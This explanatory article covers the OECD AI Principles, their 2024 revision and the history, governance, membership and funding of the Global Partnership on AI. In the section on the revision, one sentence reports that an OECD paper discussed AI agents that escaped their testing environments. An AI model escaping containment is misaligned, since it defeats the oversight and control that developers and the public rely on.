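# The OECD AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)

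## What the OECD AI Principles say and what they commit a country to

The OECD AI Principles are ten principles for building, using and governing artificial intelligence (AI). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted them in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) launched in June 2020 with the Principles as its foundation. It promotes responsible AI, and its members are 46 countries and the European Union. GPAI and the OECD's own AI work have been a single partnership since July 2024.

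The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of 38 countries, most of them wealthy democracies, whose governments compare policies and agree on common standards. The AI Principles are the core of a Recommendation by its governing body, the OECD Council. A Recommendation is not legally binding, unlike a Council Decision, which binds every member that did not abstain from it. The notes that accompany the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe a Recommendation as a political commitment, which the OECD expects the countries that adhere to it to "do their best to implement". The vast majority of the about 270 OECD instruments in force in June 2025 were also not legally binding (OECD, 2025).

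### Who has adhered, and to what

Countries and bodies that have formally made the commitment are called adherents. They include all 38 OECD members. Non-members can also join, because the Recommendation contains an open invitation to "take due account of, and adhere to" it. The text sets no entrance test, fee or procedure for doing so.

Forty-two countries adopted the Principles at the start: the OECD's 36 members at the time and six non-members, Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD. Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had also adopted the Principles by December 2023, according to the OECD's (2024) implementation report to its ministers. The European Union brought the number of adherents to 47 by May 2024, when the OECD (2024)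 announced the latest revision of the text.

Saudi Arabia adhered to the Recommendation in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) put the number of adherents from outside the OECD at ten, which brings the total to 48. The OECD's overview page still gave the total as 47 in January 2026, but Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026, and GPAI admits new countries only if they adhere to the Recommendation.

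An adherent undertakes to promote and implement five principles that apply to everyone who builds or uses AI, and to follow five recommendations in its own policies and in its dealings with other countries. It accepts no deadline and no duty to report. The only deadline in the text applies to the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, which must report to the OECD Council on implementation within five years of the latest revision (by May 2029) and at least every ten years after that. Companies do not adhere to the Recommendation, which only "calls on" them to apply the five general principles according to their roles.

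### The ten principles

In May 2018 the committee agreed to form an expert group, which grew to more than 50 members from government, business, trade unions, civil society and academia. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. In mid-March the committee approved a draft based on the group's final paper, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019.

The first five principles concern values. Most of them address "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life, from design to retirement. The term covers both the company that writes a diagnostic program and the hospital that runs it.

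- 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Everyone with a stake in AI should steer it towards outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as greater human capabilities, smaller inequalities and a healthier environment.
- 1.2, the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. AI actors should respect all of these throughout a system's life, and should put safeguards in place, such as human oversight.
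- 1.3, transparency and explainability. AI actors should make people aware when they are dealing with an AI system and give a general idea of what it can and cannot do. Anyone whom an output harms should get enough information to challenge it.
- 1.4, robustness, security and safety. A system should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk, in normal use and also under foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions.
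- 1.5, accountability. AI actors answer for the proper working of their systems and for respect of the other four principles. They should keep data, processes and decisions traceable, and manage risk at every stage.

The other five are recommendations to governments, which should pay special attention to small and medium-sized firms when they follow them.

- 2.1, investing in AI research and development. Governments should consider long-term public investment, and encourage private investment, in research on technical problems and on AI's social, legal and ethical implications. The same goes for open-source tools and for open datasets that respect privacy.
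- 2.2, fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem. Governments should widen access to data, computing power, networks and know-how. One device they should consider is the data trust, through which people or organisations manage and share data together.
- 2.3, shaping an enabling interoperable governance and policy environment. Governments should ease the path from research to deployment, for instance by letting developers try out systems in controlled conditions. They should review their existing rules, and co-operate with other jurisdictions so that different sets of rules can work together.
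- 2.4, building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation. Governments should equip people with the skills to use AI. They should also support workers whom it displaces, through training, social protection and access to new jobs.
- 2.5, international co-operation. Governments, those of developing countries included, should work together to advance the Principles, promote global technical standards and develop comparable indicators for measuring AI and progress on the Principles themselves.

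Much of the second half is about promoting the development and use of AI. Governments should fund it, supply it with data and computing power, and help bring it to market. This fits an economic organisation, and the preamble makes the economic aim explicit. In it, ministers recognise trust as "a key enabler of digital transformation" and speak of making trustworthiness a competitive advantage. On this view, safeguards both protect people and help the technology spread.

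### What counts as an AI system

The Principles apply only to an "AI system", so their scope depends on how that term is defined. Since November 2023 it has meant a machine-based system that has "explicit or implicit objectives" and infers from its input how to produce outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The definition adds that systems differ in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

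The spam filter in an email account fits the OECD's definition of an AI system. Its input is the incoming mail and the messages that users have marked as junk. Its objective is explicit if an engineer wrote it in as a rule, such as keeping out advertising, and implicit if the filter derived it from the users' marks. From this input the filter infers how likely a new message is to be junk, which is a prediction, and moves the message out of the inbox, which is a decision. The inbox is the virtual environment. The filter has some autonomy, since it moves mail without a user's approval, and it is adaptive if it goes on learning from users' marks after its release. The definition doesn't specify a technique or a minimum level of ability, so it also covers the most powerful chatbot.

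The OECD published its first definition in 2019 and revised it to this wording on 8 November 2023. The revision clarified that objectives can be implicit and that machines as well as people can provide the input. It added "content" to the outputs, so the definition clearly covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). It also replaced "real" with "physical", partly to match the vocabulary of other international bodies. The definition mentions adaptiveness because some systems continue to change once they are in use. The OECD made these changes six months ahead of the rest of its review, and European Union legislators took up the new definition in the AI Act.

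### The revision of May 2024

In its report to ministers, the OECD judged the Principles "fit for purpose overall" but proposed changes. When it announced the revision, it linked it to the arrival of general-purpose and generative AI. Neither term appears in the ten principles. The drafters instead wrote about effects such as disinformation, which should help the text stay relevant as technology develops.

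| Subject | 2019 text | Text since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| False information | No mention | AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. Where technically feasible, mechanisms should bolster "information integrity" |
| Misuse | Appears only under robustness, as "foreseeable use or misuse" | Safeguards should also deal with deliberate misuse, accidental misuse and use outside the intended purpose |
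| Explanations | Plain information on the factors and logic behind an output, for people who want to challenge it | Also covers capabilities, limitations and sources of data, but the plain account is due only "where feasible and useful" |
| Systems that misbehave | No mention | Mechanisms to override, repair or retire them |
| Traceability and risk management | Part of robustness (1.4) | Part of accountability (1.5), with co-operation between AI actors, suppliers and users |
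| Risks named in the text | Privacy, digital security, safety and bias | Adds human rights, labour rights and intellectual property, and narrows "bias" to "harmful bias" |
| Environment | "Protecting natural environments" | Adds "environmental sustainability" |
| Rules across borders | An "enabling policy environment" | An "interoperable" one as well |

The revised wording on explanations gives AI actors a longer list of things to disclose, but it weakens the provision for people harmed by an AI system. The OECD describes the change as a clarification. Under the 2019 wording, those people were to receive plain information about the factors and logic behind the outcome. Now they are to receive "information" with which to challenge it, and a plain account of the reasoning only where feasible. That qualification is realistic, because developers often cannot explain in simple terms why a large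 neural network produced a particular output, but it makes the provision less useful to someone refused a loan by a bank's software.

The clause on systems that misbehave is the closest the Principles come to addressing the fear that humans could lose control of AI. It says that if a system risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour, there should be mechanisms to ensure that it can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The OECD linked the proposal for this clause to discussions of loss of control at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. The clause is weak because the mechanisms need exist only "as appropriate" and it doesn't name who has to build them. Responsibility comes through principle 1.5, which makes AI actors accountable for respecting the other principles. The clause also doesn't require a human to do the overriding,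 although the OECD's summary of the change refers to override "by human interaction".

*Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post on the revision, held that the Principles deal with tangible risks such as cybersecurity and privacy violations, not "hypothetical scenarios". The post gives its authors' views, not the OECD's. This distinction was already hard to reconcile with the override clause, and later events have made it harder. By December 2026, the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* was discussing AI agents that had actually escaped their testing environments.

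### What the broad wording gained and what it cost

The drafters' main choice was to make the principles broad and not legally binding. The first benefit was speed, with about eight months between the experts' first meeting and adoption. Negotiators at the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation, did not finish the text of a binding AI treaty until March 2024, though they also started later.

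The other gain was wide agreement. Forty-two governments accepted the text at once, and in June 2019, at their summit in Osaka, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed (some OECD documents say "endorsed") a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from it. The G20 includes China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, none of which was among the adherents to the OECD text at the end of 2023. So the ideas gained support beyond the countries that had committed to them, which probably would not have happened so soon after adoption if the text had created legal duties.

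*Evolving with innovation* also argues for keeping the Principles non-binding, because governments differ in their laws and resources and a non-binding text lets each adapt the Principles at a pace it can manage. The OECD reports a high level of implementation for its standards in general, which it attributes to evidence, consensus, practical toolkits and periodic reviews. However, this is the OECD's assessment of its own standards, and it does not compare them with binding rules.

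An adherent that ignores a principle breaks no law and faces no penalty. *AI Watch*, the law firm White & Case's tracker of AI rules, finds no compliance or oversight requirements in the Recommendation, so what a developer has to do depends on each state. States can also interpret the same words very differently. "Appropriate to the context" qualifies several of the values, and governments need only "consider" public investment in research or controlled testing. The EU has a law that bans some uses of AI and requires checks on others before they reach the market. The United Kingdom, in its 2023 policy paper, chose non-binding principles and left the rest to existing regulators. The OECD cites both as examples of work under the Recommendation, and the wording allows both.

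Vagueness also hampers countries that want to comply. When the OECD sent adherents a questionnaire in December 2023, most reported that adhering had helped them, for instance as a foundation for national policy. Those that reported trouble said their main difficulty was turning high-level values into practical measures. Several added that the Principles alone may not be enough to deal with AI's risks and that regulation would also be needed.

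Still, the same 42 governments would probably not have agreed to a binding text in 2019. The realistic alternatives were a treaty among fewer countries or no common text at all. The broadly supported Principles have not prevented stricter agreements, and the Council of Europe's negotiators took their treaty's definition of an AI system from the OECD.

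## How GPAI was built on the Principles and run as a hosted body, 2018 to 2024

The idea for GPAI is older than the OECD AI Principles. On 7 June 2018, shortly before a G7 summit, Canada and France proposed an "international study group" on AI. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* describes a group of government experts, scientists, companies and civil society representatives. The group would work independently, with a small permanent staff, to analyse where the technology was heading and what effects its use would have.

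### From a panel to a partnership

By December 2018 the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and ministers from Canada and France announced its mandate at a G7 conference on AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Under the mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would write reports and assessments when its members asked for them, follow AI work elsewhere and look for gaps. Its model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that helped establish a consensus on the climate crisis, according to a news report in a Dutch government mailing (Rijksoverheid's *G7 science ministers pledge to launch 'Global AI Partnership'*).

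The United States was the only G7 country to stay out. In January 2020, the White House held that the planned body, by then named GPAI, was unnecessary and would slow AI development, particularly at American companies. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, feared that it "could be too heavy-handed", according to an editorial in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2020).

Four months later the United States joined, and its officials gave China as the reason. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, accused authoritarian regimes of using AI to violate rights, citing China's reported use of AI to punish critics of its response to the Covid-19 pandemic. He made the accusation in a newspaper article of 27 May, and the White House published an extract as *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020). Kratsios also told the Associated Press that Chinese companies were trying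 to shape United Nations standards on facial recognition and surveillance.

In that interview, in Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Joins International AI Panel*, Kratsios also gave a second explanation, that a year of negotiations had changed the group's scope. He said the United States had worked hard to make clear that the group would "not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". The two explanations are compatible, since rivalry with China gave the United States a reason to join and the narrower scope removed its reason for staying out. It's less clear how much the scope narrowed, because the 2018 mandate referred to analysis to "guide AI policy development" but never gave the panel power to set rules.

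The official record dates GPAI's launch to 15 June 2020, when its 15 founding members issued a joint statement. A press account, Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), dates it to 28 May, when G7 technology ministers agreed to start the partnership. The founding members were the seven G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the European Union, which was still completing its formal accession.

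GPAI kept most of the structure planned for the panel. An undated draft from the French economy ministry, the Direction générale des Entreprises' *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, already included a steering committee, working groups, a secretariat and a yearly plenary of experts. But the panel was meant to collect and assess knowledge, whereas GPAI's founders wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects (GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020)). GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) later ruled out work on national defence and directed it to focus on applying AI and the Principles, not on "developing high-level AI norms or policy".

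GPAI also required less of governments than the French draft, which would have committed participating countries to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. GPAI's ministers only had to welcome and discuss what the experts produced. GPAI formally kept some of the climate model, as it still had the task of assessing scientific information on AI's impacts, including options for "adaptation and mitigation". In 2022, though, the experts' annual report mainly reviewed their own projects.

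### How the Principles became a condition of membership

The panel was to have its own declaration of values, but the OECD had adopted the Principles by the time GPAI started, and the founders used those instead. In their joint statement, they promised to support AI that respects human rights and "our shared democratic values, as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI".

The terms of reference made this a condition of entry. An applicant could either adhere to the Recommendation itself or endorse Annex A of the terms, which reproduces the ten principles word for word. The second option was for governments that accepted the principles but had not adhered to the Recommendation. India, a founding member of GPAI, is the clearest example.

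The annex contained only the Recommendation's principles, without its definition of an AI system. It was a copy of the 2019 text, and changing it took a two-thirds vote of GPAI's ministers. So when the OECD revised the Principles in May 2024, the revision did not automatically apply to members that had joined through the annex.

GPAI's enforcement rules were stricter than the OECD's, because a member could lose its place. A simple majority of GPAI's steering committee or of its council of officials could open a review of whether a member was acting consistently with the Principles. If two-thirds of the ministers then found that the member had not met its commitments, its membership ended.

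### Why it was separate from the OECD

OECD staff in Paris served as GPAI's secretariat. The founders expected this to connect GPAI's technical work with the OECD's policy work. Even so, every GPAI publication had to state that GPAI was "a separate entity from the OECD" and that the opinions in the publication were not those of the OECD or its members.

GPAI was separate from the OECD because its own members had the final say on decisions and funded the secretariat through voluntary contributions. The OECD was a permanent observer, so its officials could attend every meeting and join the discussion but had no vote. The secretariat handled the governments' meetings and paperwork but had no part in the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work.

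This arrangement gave India and Singapore, which are not OECD members, the same vote as France or the United States. It also let the experts publish their views without committing the OECD's governments to them. The weakness was that GPAI had its own council but no staff or premises, and it would need a new host if the hosting agreement ended.

### Who decided what

The terms of reference that ministers approved in Tokyo on 22 November 2022 divided the work as follows.

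| Body | Who belonged to it | Main powers and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial Council | Ministers or their deputies from all members, once a year | Admitted members, approved themes, set up expert centres |
| Executive Council | Officials from all members, three times a year | Approved projects and the budget, appointed experts |
| Steering Committee | Six government representatives and six experts | Turned project proposals into a yearly work plan |
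| Multistakeholder Experts Group (MEG) | All GPAI experts | Proposed themes, reviewed results, wrote an annual report |
| Working groups | Experts assigned by the Steering Committee | Proposed projects and carried them out |
| Expert centres | Staff in Montréal and Paris | Organised the experts' meetings, managed project money and contracts |

The four working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The Montréal centre, CEIMIA, supported the first two groups, and a centre at the French research institute Inria supported the other two. In December 2023 the members chose a third centre, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) in Tokyo, to work on generative AI.

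Experts took part as individuals, and GPAI did not pay them. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) put the expected commitment at six to eight hours a month.

Experts influenced projects, but governments controlled which ones went ahead. A working group could propose a project, and the Steering Committee, which included both experts and governments, could reshape it after consulting the group, but only the Executive Council could approve it. If anyone objected to a Steering Committee decision, it needed a two-thirds majority, or eight votes when all 12 seats were filled. Neither the experts nor the governments could win a disputed vote alone, but either side could block one. A single member could also veto a significant outside contribution to a project.

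The 2022 terms gave governments more power than they had under the arrangements of November 2021. The Steering Committee previously had five government representatives and six experts. The new terms added a sixth government seat, making the numbers equal, and reserved one government seat for an emerging or developing country. The committee had also set up the working groups and recommended new members. Now it could only propose working groups and comment on applicants, while the Executive Council decided on the groups and recommended new members. The new terms also replaced a general expectation of voluntary contributions with equal shares for all members, unless the Council granted an exception. Contributions were still voluntary, so GPAI could not require members to pay their shares.

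### What the projects produced

The data governance group, for example, had a project on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data from several organisations without exposing the underlying records. The group hoped that these technologies would make more data available for socially useful AI. It planned a practical demonstration, guidance for data scientists, a campaign to build confidence in the technology, and guidelines for developing it further.

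The Steering Committee recommended the project and the Council approved it as part of the 2022 work plan. In the first phase, the experts chose two problems for the demonstration, pandemic resilience and sustainable transport, and found a government partner in Singapore. For 2023, they planned to show data moving easily between organisations and countries in both cases.

By March 2024 the project had produced what CEIMIA's *Activity Report* described as "an introductory technical demonstration of a privacy-enhancing technology". Singapore had contributed C$1.5 million, and getting a government to fund the experts' idea was an achievement. CEIMIA called the project the first multilateral collaboration to demonstrate the technology, but this was an early step towards the wider adoption that the project was meant to encourage.

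Other projects had also got as far as a report or a prototype by late 2022, when GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* reviewed 13 of them. The future of work group had collected 140 examples of workplace AI from more than 15 countries over three years, and had written ten principles for fair work with AI. Another group had built a web portal to help small firms find AI suppliers, and France, Germany, Poland and Singapore had tested it. The responsible AI group had designed a way for social media companies to study whether their recommendation systems push users towards extremist content. It had persuaded international forums on online extremism to pursue pilot projects, but the fact-finding study with a company was still a plan for 2023.

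The review reports each project's "Impact", which it defines as what the project had delivered and how it contributed to GPAI's priorities and to the United Nations' development goals. By that definition, a published report counts as impact even if no government or company acts on it. The experts were also judging their own work, since an editorial committee of MEG members, including the working groups' co-chairs, led the drafting. The review wasn't very careful either, as the stated aims of the fair work project are copied from the project listed before it.

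The experts' main priority for 2023 was a closer connection with member governments, which they wanted "reviewed and strengthened in practical and meaningful ways". Their first recommendation was that governments pick projects to adopt, by joining a project's steering group or helping to expand it. Joanna Shields, the MEG's outgoing chair, wrote that governments needed to trust the experts and turn their research into action. This emphasis suggests that governments were not using the experts' work regularly, although there were exceptions, such as British funding for a catalogue of data on cutting carbon emissions.

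CEIMIA's later figures are more favourable. By March 2024 it counted 50 deliverables from 28 projects, and classed 34 of the deliverables as "real-world, applied". It had invested more than C$3.5 million in starting projects and attracted over C$7.7 million more, most of it from the United Kingdom and Singapore. These totals include projects that CEIMIA ran outside GPAI, and they too are self-reported. They still show that the model could attract money but relied heavily on a few governments.

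Outside opinion of GPAI became less favourable. In early 2021, *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence*, from the American think tank Brookings, called GPAI "perhaps the most comprehensive effort" to establish a common approach to AI and valued the place given to experts from outside government. GPAI was then less than a year old, so this was a judgement of its design. *A new institution for governing AI*, a Brookings commentary published in 2024 after the merger, concluded that GPAI had struggled to find a suitable structure, a stable budget and a clear mission.

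GPAI's own rules support much of that criticism. Projects went through several layers of approval, and funding was voluntary. The mission had shifted from assessing knowledge about AI to running applied projects, though GPAI had not fully given up the first aim. CEIMIA's figures show that the experts did produce work, which partly answers the criticism, but the figures don't address the structure or the mission.

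### How hosting ended

The secretariat's place at the OECD depended on a memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD, which was due to expire in December 2023. GPAI's members spent part of that year trying to negotiate a new one but failed. They then supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, to give themselves time to agree on a lasting arrangement. At their 2023 summit they also accepted a proposal from India, then the chair, for a small working group on GPAI's future.

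The main public account of what followed is a concept note by GPAI (2024), which the secretariat wrote at the members' request. The working group, which began with 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it gave the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its governance structure and move the secretariat outside the OECD, or it could merge with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. The Council chose the merger the same day.

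According to the note, the merger would make use of what the two bodies had in common, cut costs and duplication, and give GPAI the OECD's established practices for meetings and publications. The argument about duplication was strong. The OECD's own expert network, ONE AI, had six groups on subjects such as data and privacy, risk and accountability, and the climate effects of computing. GPAI had groups on data governance and responsible AI, and it had already written a report with the OECD on the environmental effects of computing. The OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* page adds a wider reason, that AI initiatives around the world were starting to overlap or diverge.

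The case for an outside secretariat has to be inferred. Such a secretariat would have preserved GPAI's own council and voting rules and kept it outside the OECD's rules of procedure. That would have mattered most to members outside the OECD and to experts who valued their independence. Members' conditions for the merger suggest that they had such worries. They wanted to keep GPAI's identity, include a broad range of countries, make sure the operation served its members, and keep the experts and their centres involved. One member, unnamed in the note, later asked for clearer wording on equal treatment and control of the budget.

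Lack of time was probably another reason for the merger. On 7 March the members had less than four months of hosting left, and the other option would have required them to find a new host, staff and funding in that period.

The note's history of the decision reports only that the 2023 talks "did not conclude successfully", without explaining why. It also doesn't record which members preferred an outside secretariat or whether the Council voted. The talks could have failed because of disagreement over money, control or the OECD's role, and without these details it is hard to tell whether members wanted a merger or settled for one.

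The last steps were rushed. The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June 2024 and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as consent. The hosting arrangement ran out two days later, and the OECD's secretary-general announced the merger in July.

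## Joining, deciding, paying and publishing in GPAI since July 2024

The merged GPAI works under the concept note that GPAI's Executive Council approved in June 2024. Ministers attached the note to the New Delhi Declaration of July 2024, in which GPAI (2024) announced the integrated partnership. Members now make all decisions by consensus, so any one government can block a proposal.

| Body | Who belongs to it | How often it meets | What it does |
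|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers from all members | Once a year, unless members change the frequency | Gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions |
| Plenary | Representatives of all members | At least twice a year | Adopts the work programme and budget, admits members, approves reports |
| Steering Group | Interested members, the expert centres and other stakeholders | About once a month | Prepares proposals for the Plenary, but decides nothing itself |

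The chair or co-chairs change every year and lead all three bodies. A secretariat of OECD staff organises the meetings and carries out the work programme.

Business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community attend the Plenary as observers, so they can take part in discussions but not in decisions. The expert centres in Montréal, Paris and Tokyo and the co-chairs of the expert groups have the same status. All of these observers can also propose projects in the Steering Group. Other countries and international organisations can observe the Plenary if its members agree.

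Members take part on an "equal footing", whether or not they belong to the OECD. India has the same power as the United States to shape the agenda or block a new member, and the OECD committed to opening secretariat jobs to nationals of every member. But this equality has limits. GPAI follows the OECD's rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the OECD's overall budget, which the OECD Council adopts without India or Brazil taking part. The first Steering Group, which combined two older committees, consisted of the European Union and 15 countries, of which only India and Serbia were outside the OECD.

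### Joining

The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists three conditions for joining. A country must adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI, show that it takes an active part in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights" at home and abroad, and show that it can nominate experts who know enough about AI to be useful.

A country that wants to join starts by emailing the secretariat. After a preliminary check, the country may be invited to fill in an application form, which goes to all members as submitted. The country may attend GPAI meetings while members consider its application. If every member agrees, the country and the OECD exchange letters to make the membership official.

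The old GPAI looked for much the same qualities in applicants (GPAI, 2021) but was easier to join. Admission took a two-thirds vote of ministers, so with 29 members an applicant could succeed despite nine objections, whereas a single objection is now enough to block one. The merger also closed the route through Annex A of the old terms of reference, which India, Senegal and Serbia must have used, since they were not adherents. They kept their membership, but a new applicant in their position would have to adhere first.

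Members must keep meeting the three conditions after they join, but the concept note has no equivalent of the old procedure that let two-thirds of ministers end a membership.

GPAI had 28 member countries before the merger and 44 after it, plus the European Union in both cases. All 16 additional countries were OECD members that had not joined the original GPAI. According to the OECD, the six members from outside the OECD were Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Their share of the member countries fell from 21% to 14%.

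Malta and Saudi Arabia, both high-income countries, joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46 countries and the share from outside the OECD to 17%. Ministers had promised in the New Delhi Declaration to pursue a diverse membership "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries".

Governments see various benefits in belonging to GPAI. Malta's economy minister, Silvio Schembri, spoke of a chance to shape AI governance and of access to global expertise, according to his ministry's *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The Saudi state news agency expected membership to attract foreign investment, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026). Romania has adhered to the Recommendation but isn't a member of GPAI. Its economy minister, Bogdan Ivan, described taking part in a GPAI meeting as a step towards joining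 the OECD, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*.

Saudi Arabia's entry raises the question of how strictly members apply the human rights condition. The country is an absolute monarchy, and human rights organisations have long criticised its treatment of dissidents. Since members decide by consensus, none can have blocked its application. The public summary of the ministers' meeting that welcomed the two countries does not explain how Saudi Arabia met the condition. GPAI's founders appealed to "shared democratic values" in 2020, but judging by this case, a formal commitment to the Principles now counts for more than a country's system of government.

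### Paying

Most members pay no separate fee. The OECD's core budget, to which all 38 OECD countries contribute, covers most of the secretariat's costs, and members that don't contribute to that budget pay €20,000 a year.

Before the merger, the contribution towards the secretariat was €54,000 a year. A country such as Senegal now pays €20,000, which is 63% less. The eight member countries outside the OECD together owe €160,000 a year. Six of them were already members before the merger, and their combined bill fell from €324,000 to €120,000. The other two, Malta and Saudi Arabia, joined too late to have paid the old rate.

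These sums leave out most of what GPAI costs. The concept note doesn't include the secretariat's total budget, but €160,000 would probably pay for only one or two officials, so OECD members must be paying for most of it. The country that chairs the Council is expected to pay for its meeting. Canada, France and Japan fund their own expert centres, and any member can contribute voluntarily to a project. The note also doesn't include what the European Union pays.

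The new arrangement should give GPAI a steadier income, since the old contributions were voluntary. It also makes GPAI dependent on a budget that only OECD members control.

### Publishing

The secretariat first drafts an outline for a GPAI report with the relevant experts. The Steering Group comments on the outline, followed by the Plenary. The secretariat then writes the full text in consultation with the experts and submits it to the Plenary, whose members receive documents three weeks before a meeting. Members can ask for changes or approve the report. Once they have approved it and released it from restricted circulation, it appears with the GPAI and OECD logos.

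GPAI's project on agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) shows how much contact with governments such work now involves. In June 2025 the secretariat told the Plenary that it was preparing the project with the Tokyo centre, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Center’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). That November it included the project in its proposals for the 2026 work plan. At a workshop the same week, the centre presented its plan to collect examples of agentic AI in use, and participants asked it to include more countries and subjects, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025).

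By June 2026 the centre had interviewed companies and other organisations in several countries. Its head, Yuko Harayama, presented the resulting case studies to the Plenary, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026). Governments had by then heard about the project at three Plenary meetings within a year.

Experts can avoid most of this procedure if they give up the GPAI logo. The concept note allows them to run projects under a separate "affiliated brand". They send their proposal to the members through the secretariat, and the members have three weeks to comment on it and on the use of the brand. The note doesn't specify what happens if a member objects. These projects receive no money from GPAI's budget, and the Plenary doesn't have to approve the results.

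In practice the brand appears to be "GPAI Associated Projects". The three centres are supporting nine of them in 2026, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. One project offers mentors to teams that want to put responsible AI into practice. Another brings data owners and AI developers together to work out legal, technical and economic terms for sharing training data.

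Ideas for such projects come from a yearly workshop, which the centres also run under the associated label. CEIMIA, the Montréal centre, led the organisation of the 2026 workshop, held in Brazil on 19 and 20 May at the invitation of the country's science ministry. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) reports that 75 government representatives and experts from more than 15 countries attended. They discussed AI literacy, international co-operation, control over data, and cultural and linguistic diversity in AI models. The previous workshop, in Tokyo in May 2025, drew more than 170 people, according to the OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025).

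The Tokyo workshop led to two projects that the centres are launching in 2026. One will build datasets and models for a wider range of languages and cultures, and the other is an online platform where organisations can test and share good practice.

### What the experts gained and lost

Before the merger, experts could block decisions in GPAI's Steering Committee. Some had nominated themselves, and GPAI planned to take in 15 such experts in 2021. Now members nominate the experts, the secretariat can invite others, and none of them has a vote in any governing body. There are many more of them, however. The OECD counts over 500 in the expert community, compared with 100 to 150 in the old experts' group in 2021. (Its page on the centres has a figure of more than 240, but that page also gives the old total of 44 countries, so it may be out of date.)

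In return, the experts have better access to governments, which was their main request in 2022. The heads of all three centres presented their projects to the Plenary in June 2026. A report that every member has approved should also be harder for governments to ignore than the old GPAI reports were, though approving it doesn't oblige them to act on it.

Any government can hold up the experts' findings if it dislikes them. This matters little for a study of how companies use AI agents, but it would probably rule out a GPAI report that criticised a member's use of facial recognition. An associated project could take on that subject more easily, but it would lack the authority of the Plenary's approval and would need a centre or sponsor willing to pay.

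The centres must also consider their own governments. CEIMIA noted that the themes of the workshop in Brazil "reflect Canadian priorities", and said it meant to align its future work with Canada's AI strategy. Its executive director, Sophie Fallaha, called the workshop "an incredible source of material" for projects useful to member countries. CEIMIA had organised the workshop itself, but her comment suggests that the centre values its closeness to governments. That closeness may suit the centres better than it suits individual experts, who no longer have a formal way to resist a government's objections.

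### Deciding

The first Council after the merger, held in Belgrade on 4 December 2024, showed how consensus works in practice. The meeting lasted two and a half hours, and ministers already had a negotiated draft declaration. Someone suggested adding a reference to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The chair left it out because members did not all agree, according to GPAI's summary record (2025).

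Five months earlier, in the New Delhi Declaration, GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to the same UNESCO text. Sixteen countries had joined in between, but the record doesn't name the objectors, so it's unclear whether the objections came from the new members.

The agreed draft still took time to adopt. One delegation stated in writing how it understood the word "gender". Another needed more time for approval at home, and the declaration could take effect only when every delegation had finished. The European Union's member states approved the declaration on 19 December, as the Council of the European Union's *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE* (2024) records. A week later, Serbia's science ministry announced its adoption, according to the Serbian news agency Tanjug (2024).

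The Belgrade Declaration (GPAI, 2024) was cautious. In it, GPAI promised to keep analysing subjects ranging from employment to biotechnology, and looked forward to new members from developing and emerging economies. It also confirmed that the merged body's name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". The most concrete commitment was for ministers to meet again in Bratislava.

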